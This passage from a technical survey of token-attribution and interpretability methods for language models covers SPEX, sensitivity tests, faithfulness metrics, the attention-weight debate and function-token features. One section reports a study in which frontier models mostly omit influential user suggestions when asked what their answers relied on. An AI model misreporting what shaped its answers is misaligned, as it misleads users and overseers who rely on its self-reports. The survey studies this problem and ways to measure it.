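S is the set of tokens that remain, and |S∩T| is the number of them that belong to T. The coefficient for T is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either on or off. In the two small cases, each single token has a coefficient of −¼. The pair has a coefficient of −¼ if either token is enough and +¼ if both are needed.

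SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large, and finds them as follows:

1. It runs the model on a planned batch of masked texts. The plan sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, and the results reveal only the total in each bin. If large coefficients are rare, many bins contain just one.
2. It repeats the batch with a chosen set of tokens switched between masked and unmasked. This reverses the sign of c(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched tokens.
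3. Across several repeats, the pattern of sign changes identifies the tokens in T. SPEX plans the switches with an error-correcting code, the kind of code that repairs noisy transmissions, so that it can still identify T when some results are noisy.
4. It uses the groups it has found to update its estimates and searches the bins again.

Kang and colleagues applied this to inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the model's output on 10,000 random maskings per text, and SPEX improved on one-at-a-time scoring by up to 20%. In a case study, they changed the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the people on the track. 92.1% of the time, GPT-4o mini still wrongly rejected the statement that one should not pull the lever. One-at-a-time scoring attributed this error to the two uses of "trolley".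 With SPEX, they found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer as a group. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. This fits the result, though they did not trace it to the training data.

On questions that require facts from several documents, they also compared SPEX's groups with sentences that people had marked as evidence. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the marked sentences are only a flat list. Overlap with the list can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them as the interaction scores imply.

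SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using a pattern in how parts interact. In film reviews and captioned images, when a group of parts had a large coefficient, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member did too. Decision trees suit this pattern because they split on one token and then on another within each branch. ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then calculates the coefficients from the trees. Across four datasets, it predicted the outputs about 15 to 25% better than the lasso. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full set of trees. The trees did worse in simulations where large groups mattered but their subgroups didn't.

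Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees on masked inputs, but extracts Shapley interactions from them directly and much faster. It can then estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. On 54 datasets, most of them tabular rather than text, its estimates were closer to the exact values than ProxySPEX's, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helped with fewer than 30 inputs or a very large number of runs, but could make the estimates less accurate on longer inputs. These comparisons test how accurately the method estimates Shapley interactions, not whether those interactions are the right measure of reliance.

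Modeling interactions may also be unnecessary if the aim is only to find the most important parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a method without interaction terms to search for the attention components that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. With 300 runs over the whole model, the method did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over three layers. However, this was a weak version of ProxySPEX, since Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 runs in similar experiments, and the comparison concerned parts of the model rather than tokens.

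### When the interface returns only text

ContextCite and most uses of SPEX need the probability of a given response, but some commercial interfaces return only text. That text varies between requests even when the prompt stays the same, so a single response to an edited prompt can't show whether the edit caused any difference.

Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, introduced, compares sets of responses instead:

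1. It splits the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks.
2. For each of these tokens, GPT-4 suggests a few close substitutes.
3. The model answers the original prompt 40 times and each edited prompt 40 times.
4. An embedding model turns every response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings lie close together even if their wording differs.
5. The method computes the energy distance between the two sets of responses, which is 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between a response to the original prompt and a response to the edited one. B and C are the average distances within each set.
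6. It mixes the 80 responses, splits them at random into two sets of 40 and recomputes the distance, 500 times in all. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one.
7. It averages the distances and the p-values over all substitutes for the token and all places where the token occurs.

In an invented example, A is 0.30, B is 0.20 and C is 0.24, so the energy distance is 0.60 − 0.44 = 0.16. If only 5 of the 500 random splits reach 0.16, the p-value is 0.01, and sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. (The formula in the main text of the paper uses similarities in place of distances, which would reverse the sign, but the published code uses distances.)

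The substitutes are a weak point. For "accused", the published list includes "alleged", "charged" and "indicted", which have different legal meanings. For a full stop, it includes a comma, an exclamation mark and an empty replacement, so the punctuation score mixes substitution with deletion.

Averaging p-values can also hide real effects. If one substitute has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is about 0.33, which looks like noise. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant average, and Rauba and colleagues took this to confirm that the model was stable. A test with too few samples would also produce this result.

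Scores from different models agreed poorly. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair of the seven models was 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings. Rauba and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to differences between the models, but sampling noise would also lower the correlations. Comparing repeated analyses of a single model would show by how much.

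The method is expensive. A 60-word prompt with three substitutes per word requires 7,200 responses, plus 40 to the original prompt.

### Sentence-level surrogates

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) move most of this computation to a training stage. They collect prompts and responses from the model under study and train two smaller networks.

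The first network, the surrogate, assigns each prompt-response pair a number called an energy. Training lowers the energy of real pairs and raises that of false ones. Some false pairs combine a prompt with a response written by a person or another model, which teaches the surrogate the style of the model under study. Others combine parts of unrelated prompts and responses, which teaches it which sentences belong together.

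The second network, the interpreter, receives a prompt, a response and a chosen sentence in the response. It learns to select a small set of prompt sentences that have low energy when paired with the chosen sentence, while the sentences left out have high energy. After training, it scores new prompts without further requests to the model under study.

Training took 20,000 requests. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a text-only version of LIME, which makes 1,000 requests per prompt and so would reach the same total after 20 prompts. ContextCite, at 32 runs per prompt, would reach it after 625 prompts, but it needs response probabilities.

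To test the scores, they asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They then chose a sentence from the biography and had the model write again, first with only the selected facts and then with only the others. A separate language model judged whether each new text still implied the chosen sentence, and they subtracted the result for the other facts from the result for the selected facts.

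| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words in the facts and the sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |

The surrogate scored higher than word matching on this measure, but text-only LIME scored higher than the surrogate on both models, and so did Gemma's own explanations of its responses. When Rezaee and colleagues measured similarity of meaning instead, word matching scored 0.240 on Llama and the surrogate scored 0.023. Biographies tend to repeat words from the facts, which favours word matching, but the result gives little evidence that the surrogate detects more than shared content.

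The surrogate learns mainly from which sentences occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its scores as observational rather than causal. An optional training stage also runs the model under study on shortened prompts. Without that stage, the surrogate's training data doesn't show what happens when a sentence is missing. The surrogate also can't score anything smaller than a sentence, so it can't help explain why a typo or a missing comma changed an answer.

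### Comparison with gradient methods

In the table, n is the number of tokens or other units that a method scores.

| Method | Access needed | Cost of explaining one output | Main ways it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Saturation; real edits are larger than the tiny shifts it measures |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Depends on the baseline; the path passes through inputs that match no text |
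| AttnLRP | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Depends on how the calculation is arranged |
| Leave-one-out | Output scores | n + 1 runs | Gives redundant tokens 0 and counts combined effects more than once |
| Exact Shapley values | Output scores | 2ⁿ runs | Give the same scores to redundant tokens and tokens that work only together |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given response | 32 to 256 runs | Misses interactions; fails if many parts matter |
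| SPEX | Output scores | About 20,000 runs for 100 parts | Fails if many groups matter |
| ProxySPEX | Output scores | About a tenth of SPEX's runs | Less accurate if large groups matter without their subgroups |
| Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis | Text only | 40 responses per substitute, plus 40 | Depends on the substitutes; averaging can hide effects |
| Energy-based surrogate | Text only | None after 20,000 training requests | May reflect shared content rather than influence |

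## Tests of whether attributions are right

Attribution methods often rank the tokens of the same text differently. To choose between them, researchers need a test of faithfulness, which is how closely an attribution matches what the model's computation depends on.

### Scoring without an answer key

Researchers usually know the right answer to a test question, but not which tokens the model used to reach its own answer. Human annotations can't show this, because annotators mark the words they consider evidence. If a model calls a review negative because of the director's name, an attribution that highlights the name is faithful, even if every annotator disagrees.

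Most tests therefore compare attributions with the model's behaviour. They take a method's top tokens and compute ERASER's comprehensiveness (the fall in probability without those tokens) and sufficiency (the fall with those tokens alone). Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the five tokens "The acting was not good", and three methods choose different tokens (the probabilities are invented):

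| Chosen tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| not, good | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| acting, was | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

A good choice has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero, so "acting" and "was" fail on both. The two measures rank the other choices, "not" alone and "not" with "good", differently. Removing "not" leaves "The acting was good", which is clear praise, while removing both words leaves a fragment with no judgement in it. The pair therefore has lower comprehensiveness than "not" alone, even though it includes "not". But the pair has better sufficiency, because keeping only those two words preserves nearly all of the model's confidence.

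Some methods also have an advantage because they compute their scores in much the same way as the test. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) note that this is true of Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time. It should in theory rank first in a test that removes tokens and measures the change in probability. Huang and Chan counted changed answers instead, and Value Zeroing still had the best average on Llama-3.1-8B.

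### Keeping the same amount of text

Choosing a fixed number of top tokens ignores the rest of the scores. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024 that uses all of them. It scales each token's score to lie between 0 and 1 and treats it as a probability. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each token's embedding with that probability and otherwise replaces it with zeros. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes the embedding with that probability. It then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. If D is that distance and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then:

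- soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or zero if that is negative
- soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀

Higher values are better on both tests. Huang and Chan found a flaw in the sufficiency test, which keeps more of the text when a method's scores are higher on average. In a 100-word text, a method with an average score of 0.1 keeps about 10 words and one with an average of 0.4 keeps about 40, so the second method can do better on the test without ranking the words any better.

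Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7 and keep their order. All methods then keep the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarised the results as the area under the curve.

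In the table, the uncorrected results are for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. The corrected results are averages over five datasets, given separately for Llama and Mistral-7B. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept | Uncorrected sufficiency | Corrected sufficiency | Corrected comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.427; 0.365 | 0.779; 0.499 |
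| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.493; 0.461 | 0.768; 0.507 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.500; 0.467 | 0.878; 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.504; 0.467 | 0.878; 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.504; 0.458 | 0.864; 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.495; 0.463 | 0.766; 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.487; 0.454 | 0.919; 0.520 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on sufficiency before the correction, but came last on both models after it. The remaining methods have similar scores, and none is clearly best.

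The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring because, even after the correction, random scores beat attention and Value Zeroing on one model, and both simple gradient methods on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need more context than a small π leaves or the methods rank their top tokens wrongly.

Grad-ELLM has the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence that it is the better method. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses for each dataset and model by picking the setting that did best on these same measures. Its lead on one model also comes entirely from a set of yes/no questions, on which all the scores are unusually large. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, below plain attention's 0.567. In a variant of the test that keeps attention at its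 original weights, so that only the content of the tokens changes, six methods beat Grad-ELLM on Llama.

### A planted answer in a long prompt

Another approach is to build a prompt in which the relevant tokens are known in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which usually measures whether a model can find a fact in a long text:

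1. They hid a sentence such as 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long passage about other things. "Hagazin" is an invented word, so the model can't know the password from training.
2. They put general instructions at the start of the prompt and a question about the password at the end.
3. They checked that the model answered "Yin".
4. They applied each attribution method to that answer and computed the hit ratio, the share of the total score that fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

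The rest of the passage is irrelevant to the password, so a perfect method would have a hit ratio of 100%. The table gives averages for Mistral-7B with the sentence hidden at different depths.

| Method | Prompt of 1,000 tokens | Prompt of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.20% | 0.72% |
| GradNorm (size of the gradient) | 10.22% | 1.17% |
| Gradient times input | 13.58% | 1.81% |
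| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 15.54% | 3.73% |
| TDD (shifts in predicted tokens) | 13.28% | 4.39% |
| AtMan (changes to attention) | 20.22% | 3.12% |
| AT2 (linear model) | 20.43% | 5.59% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 45.34% | 15.43% |

With 10,000 tokens, the six existing methods put between 94% and 99% of the total score on irrelevant text. The results for a 14-billion-parameter model were similar.

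Part of this decline occurs because the relevant text makes up only 0.72% of the long prompt, compared with 7.2% of the short one. AT2 gives that text 2.8 times its proportional share in the short prompt and 7.8 times in the long one. The total error grows because small errors on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. A reader who checks only the few highest-scoring tokens may still find the password. The errors matter more to a researcher who adds up scores by type of token, for example to compare function tokens with content tokens.

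In one example, AT2 assigned much of the misplaced score to common function words such as "the" and "of", punctuation and breaks between sentences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not distinguish tokens that attract attention from tokens that affect the output. If so, a high total score for function tokens is poor evidence that a model relies on them. This conclusion assumes that the surrounding passage does not affect how the model computes its answer, which is plausible for the passage's meaning but less certain for its punctuation.

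Zhang and colleagues developed Attention Bias Optimization, the last method in the table, and designed the test on which it does best. The method adds an adjustable number to the attention that each token receives, in all layers at once. It then searches for the numbers that make the answer most probable, with a penalty that keeps most of them small, and uses these as the scores. The penalty favours concentrated scores, which the hit ratio also favours. The method also finds tokens that would support the answer if they received more attention, which the model may not have relied on in the original run. In the longest prompts, about 85% of its total score still fell on irrelevant text.

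A second test gives Attention Bias Optimization more independent support. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 95% of tokens from long documents and asked Qwen3-14B questions about the documents. The model answered 51.2% correctly when Attention Bias Optimization scored the tokens, 36.2% when AT2 did, and none when every token had the same score.

### The dispute over attention weights

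Attention weights are already part of the model's computation, so using them as attributions takes almost no extra computation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that the weights don't show which words are responsible for a prediction. They studied recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a text word by word. The networks they studied used a single attention layer to combine the hidden states at the end.

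One test compares attention weights with other measures of importance, on the reasoning that they should agree if attention explains a prediction. On long film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores, where 1 means the same order. Gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention. In simpler models that process each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.65. This fits the distinction between a token and its position, because a recurrent network's hidden state at one word also contains information about neighbouring words.

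Jain and Wallace also expected very different attention weights to produce a different prediction. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They found other weights that focused mainly on "was" and left the prediction at 0.01 (0 is negative and 1 is positive). They argued that the two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each review, so no trained model had produced the weights they found. For a review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one prediction, so its success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be a valid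 explanation without being the only one.

They then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original, but with attention as different from the original's as possible. This was harder than changing the attention weights separately for each review, but on four datasets the new models matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention.

To test whether the alternative weights were as informative as the original ones, the researchers gave both sets to a simple network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones (1 is perfect), so the original weights did contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights also did worse than the original ones on two of the other three datasets and equally well on the third.

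Later work somewhat narrowed the case against attention as an explanation. *Attention is not not Explanation* had tested the adversarial training only on classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended it to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and there the training failed to produce different attention.

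Much of the dispute depends on what an explanation is for. Several accounts can be plausible at once, but if an explanation has to identify the tokens that the output depends on, Jain and Wallace have the stronger case. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Today's models have many attention layers, which repeatedly mix information across positions, so an attention weight in the last layer is even harder to trace to a single token. Changing attention in a running model tests its effect more directly than reading the weights does. For example, attention can be pushed towards function tokens.

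### Limits on what scores can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that some popular methods can fail to do better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, meet both conditions.

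A case with one input number shows the source of the problem. Take two models:

F(x) = x and G(x) = 4x − 3x²

F and G both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, the slope of F is 1 and the slope of G is −2. A small increase in x therefore raises F and lowers G, even though x has the same score in both.

The theorems apply to any class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, including neural networks. They show that the methods can fail, but not that they fail on most language models and texts, so they are compatible with the tests in which Integrated Gradients beat random scores. The practical advice is to choose the question about the model's behaviour that matters and test it directly by running the model on many relevant inputs. For example, to learn whether typos flip an answer, a researcher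 can introduce typos and count the flips.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set two conditions for a faithful attribution. One is agreement, which requires the scores to predict the effect of an edit to within a stated tolerance. Gradients often fail this condition for large edits, such as removing a word, because the prediction assumes that the model's output changes at a steady rate, and ordinary training does not encourage that.

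The second condition, validity, requires the edit to be of a kind that appears in the model's training data. Masking often fails this condition, and the output may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the missing word. Typos and extra commas are less of a problem because they are common in training text.

Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which built a model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. It learned by filling in masked tokens, so a masked word is a familiar input. On benchmarks it came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Training on masked text makes the effect of a missing word easier to interpret, but doesn't show how other models would respond if the same word were missing. Fine-tuning an existing model on masked text can also help, with weaker guarantees, but the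 result then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### Asking the model what it used

A user can also ask the model which information it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked such reports by removing the information. A typical prompt contained a trivia question and a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." It also asked the model to end its response by naming any information its answer depended on, or saying that there was none.

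To find out whether the suggestion mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. The suggestion was influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it and gave that answer at most once without it. It was non-influential if the model had not given the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion. They left out the cases in between. This led to two kinds of error:

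- an omission, when the model fails to name influential information;
- a false attribution, when it names information that was not influential.

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two error rates, so always naming the suggestion, never naming it, and guessing at random all score 0.50.

On 1,708 questions, eleven frontier models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66 at distinguishing influential suggestions from non-influential ones. Nine of them named only 1 to 31% of influential suggestions, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 10%. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also named 65% of non-influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, naming 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones.

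Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models to report more accurately. Their method, CREDIT, collects a model's own responses, tests whether each piece of information was influential by removing it, and corrects only the final statement. It then fine-tunes the model on the corrected responses. The table gives the results for user suggestions before and after training.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
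|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

A simple rule explains some of this success. Naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggested answer by themselves. The rule doesn't help on a harder test that uses only answers that agree with the suggestion. Qwen3-8B's score on that test rose from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned something beyond the rule.

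The training had to target the statement that the user sees. When Zhou and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its written reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final answer. The choice of training examples also mattered. CREDIT trained on suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers. Balanced accuracy then rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata, which the training had not covered, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt. Training on suggestions alone lowered the score for reports about search results from 0.72 to 0.53.

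Accurate reports of influence don't show that a model can observe its own computation, since it may have learned which questions it tends to need help with. The definition also counts information as influential only if the model would have answered differently without it, which excludes information that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues tested whole suggestions and passages, and a model that can report the influence of these may still be unable to report that a comma changed its answer.

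## What function tokens carry inside a model

Attribution methods often give high scores to words such as "the" and "of", but the scores don't show whether a model uses these words or only attends to them. Researchers have also examined what the hidden states at those positions contain.

### The function token hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues applied the linguists' distinction between function and content words to tokens. In October 2025 they proposed the function token hypothesis, that function tokens are central to how models remember. Under this hypothesis, when a model is in use, function tokens activate the features of the context that best predict the next token, and during training, predicting the content token that follows a function token drives the model to learn new features.

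A feature is a direction in a hidden state that often matches a recognisable concept. In one paper's example, the content token "Harry" activates a feature for Harry Potter. The function token "in" reactivates features for J.K. Rowling and for locations, which earlier words had introduced, and this leads the model to predict "Britain".

Zhang and colleagues sorted tokens automatically, by frequency instead of grammar. They counted 1 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, and classed the most frequent tokens as function tokens until these covered 40% of all occurrences, which gave 122. The comma (3.60% of the text), "the" (3.19%) and the full stop (2.31%) are the most frequent. The list also includes "people", "time", "said" and all ten digits, and it leaves out rarer conjunctions such as "although". "Function token" here therefore means a common token, and only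 roughly one with a grammatical role.

### Ten tokens and most of the features

Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active features at a time:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f lists how active each feature is. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained one type for Google's Gemma 2 models. In this type, σ sets an activation to zero if it is below that feature's threshold. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty for each active feature.

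Zhang and colleagues used the largest of these autoencoders, with about a million features each, to link features to tokens:

1. They ran Gemma2-9B on 10,000 documents, about 5 million tokens in total.
2. They broke down the hidden state at every token into features, separately for layers 9, 20 and 31.
3. They linked a token to a feature if the feature was active at that token at least once. Further activations added nothing.

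In layer 20, 947,341 features had a link to at least one token. The table gives the share of features that the most frequent tokens reached.

| Tokens counted | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.19% | 51.32% | 37.21% |
| Full stop and comma | 32.01% | 62.45% | 49.78% |
| Those two, "the" and the line break | 39.68% | 71.30% | 59.86% |
| Those four, "and", "to", "of", the space, "a" and "in" | 48.52% | 76.46% | 68.27% |

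Zhang and colleagues infer that function tokens have access to nearly all features. But the counting rule favours common tokens. The full stop makes up 2.31% of the text, so it occurs about 115,000 times in 5 million tokens, and each occurrence is another chance to form a link to a feature.

A rough calculation shows how large this advantage is. Suppose that a feature is active at k tokens in the sample, regardless of which tokens they are. The chance that at least one of them is a full stop is:

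1 − (1 − 0.0231)^k

With k = 31, the chance is 51.5%. The ten tokens in the table make up about 19% of the text, so a feature with only seven activations has a 77% chance of a link to at least one of them. (These shares come from Llama 3.1's tokenizer, and Gemma's differ somewhat.)

Many features are probably active more often than that. If 50 features were active at each token, as in some of the smaller Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 20, the average linked feature would be active about 260 times. Chance alone would then link almost every such feature to the full stop. But the average is a poor guide to the typical feature. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of features that are active extremely often, and most features in larger autoencoders are active less often than those in smaller ones. Features that respond only to particular words may also never be active at a full stop. Still,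 frequency alone could produce percentages as high as the published ones.

A fair test would count the different features active at equal numbers of occurrences of each token. "People" makes up 0.08% of the text, or about 4,000 tokens in a sample of this size, so researchers could compare those with 4,000 full stops. Zhang and colleagues report no control for frequency, and no later study appears to have added one to their experiment.

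The full stop is equally common in all three layers, so its frequency can't explain the difference between them. Hidden states at full stops may contain more varied information in layer 20 than in layer 9. But each layer also has its own autoencoder, whose features may be active at a different rate.

The closest thing to a frequency control comes from a study of how long features stay relevant. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature j a memory, h, that fades at a learned rate λ:

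h_j at token t = λ_j × (h_j at token t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) × (activation of j at token t)

A slow feature has a λ near one and keeps its value over many tokens, while a fast feature mostly reflects the current token. Luo and colleagues then measured where each group of features becomes active:

U = share of the group's activations that fall on a type of token / share of that type in the text

A value above one can't arise just because the type is common. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the slowest fifth of features favoured punctuation and conjunctions, and the fastest favoured nouns. The memories of the slow features also tracked the subject of the text. In a sequence of exam questions from different subjects, the slow features identified the current subject nearly as well as features the researchers had chosen using the correct labels.

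This supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which features that respond to the wider context tend to become active on punctuation and conjunctions. It doesn't show that these tokens activate most features, and Luo and colleagues caution that where a feature becomes active doesn't show what its memory contains.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) finds that, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, very common function words account for 5.7% of the features that respond to a single token, but 20.4% of those that respond to several. Function words seem to share features with other tokens more often than they have their own. This could increase the number of features linked to them, although first-layer representations contain little information from context.

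### Steering the final line break

Zhang and colleagues also followed three features through individual prompts. One prompt was "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?" A feature for speaking Chinese first became active at "Chinese", and one for Russia at "Russia". Both became active again at function tokens such as the colon, "the" and the line break. When "UK" replaced "Russia", a different combination of features was active at the same function tokens.

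They then changed the answers by adding a feature's direction to the hidden state at one position. To choose the feature for speaking Chinese:

1. They took the hidden state at the final line break of a prompt that asked for an answer in Chinese.
2. They added it to the state at the final line break of 20 prompts that did not specify a language, and picked the layer where this most often produced Chinese.
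3. They broke down the added state into features, ranked these by activation, and searched for the smallest set of top features that still changed the language. This led them to one feature in layer 26.

When asked "Where is Mount Fuji?", the model normally answered "Japan". With the Chinese feature added, it gave the same answer in Chinese, and with the Russia feature it answered "Russia". With the Chinese and UK features together, it answered "UK" in Chinese. When asked to name a university with the Russia feature added, it named Moscow State University. The Russia feature therefore changed the subject of the answer, even overriding a fact about Mount Fuji, and didn't just make the model repeat one word.

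These experiments show that the state at the final line break can control the language and subject of the answer, but not that the effect depends on the token being a line break. In Gemma's chat format, a line break comes immediately before the answer, so the model computes the first word of the answer from the state at that position. Changing the state there might have the same effect if the last token were a noun, but Zhang and colleagues did not steer a content token for comparison.

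### Predicting the next content word

The second part of the hypothesis concerns training. Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch on 627 billion tokens, one with 1.5 billion parameters and two layers, the other with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They broke down the training loss by the types of the current and next tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

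| Current token → next token | Loss, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss, 8 billion parameters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| Function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| Content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 0.61 |
| Function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 0.61 |

A loss of 4.27 corresponds to a probability of about 1.4%, and a loss of 1.64 to about 19%. Predicting a content token after a function token was the hardest task throughout training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this task dominated learning and forced the model to gather useful information from the context at function tokens.

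Content tokens are also harder to predict after function tokens for a simpler reason. Thousands of nouns can follow "the", while a content token that follows another content token often just completes a word. A high loss also doesn't show that a task contributed most to learning. The larger model improved by 0.61 on content tokens whether they followed function tokens or other content tokens, so the benefit of greater size depended on the type of the next token, not the current one.

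The smaller model also gained features during training, and the gap between frequent and rare tokens in the number of linked features widened. The tokens' frequencies in the text did not change, so something beyond frequency might be involved. Some of the growth could also come from a change in the autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues trained a new one at each stage and reduced the penalty on active features from 10 to 4 and then 2.5 to keep reconstruction quality similar, and a lower penalty allows more features to be active at once.

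Function tokens are also easier to predict than content tokens within a single run of a trained model. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used existing probes that translate the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third in the final layer. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed by the final layer. Final predictions that were function words or punctuation marks usually emerged in earlier layers than nouns or verbs did. These results concern function tokens as outputs, so they don't show how much the model relies on them in the input.

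### Recovering earlier text from one token

If function tokens gather context, their hidden states should contain information about the text before them. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested this by trying to reconstruct that text from a single token's states:

1. They ran a text through a model and collected the states at one token position from every layer.
2. A small trained network combined these into a single vector, e.
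3. A copy of the original model received only e and learned to reproduce all the text before the token.
4. The score was the loss on that text, C = −log P(earlier text | e). A lower score means an easier reconstruction.

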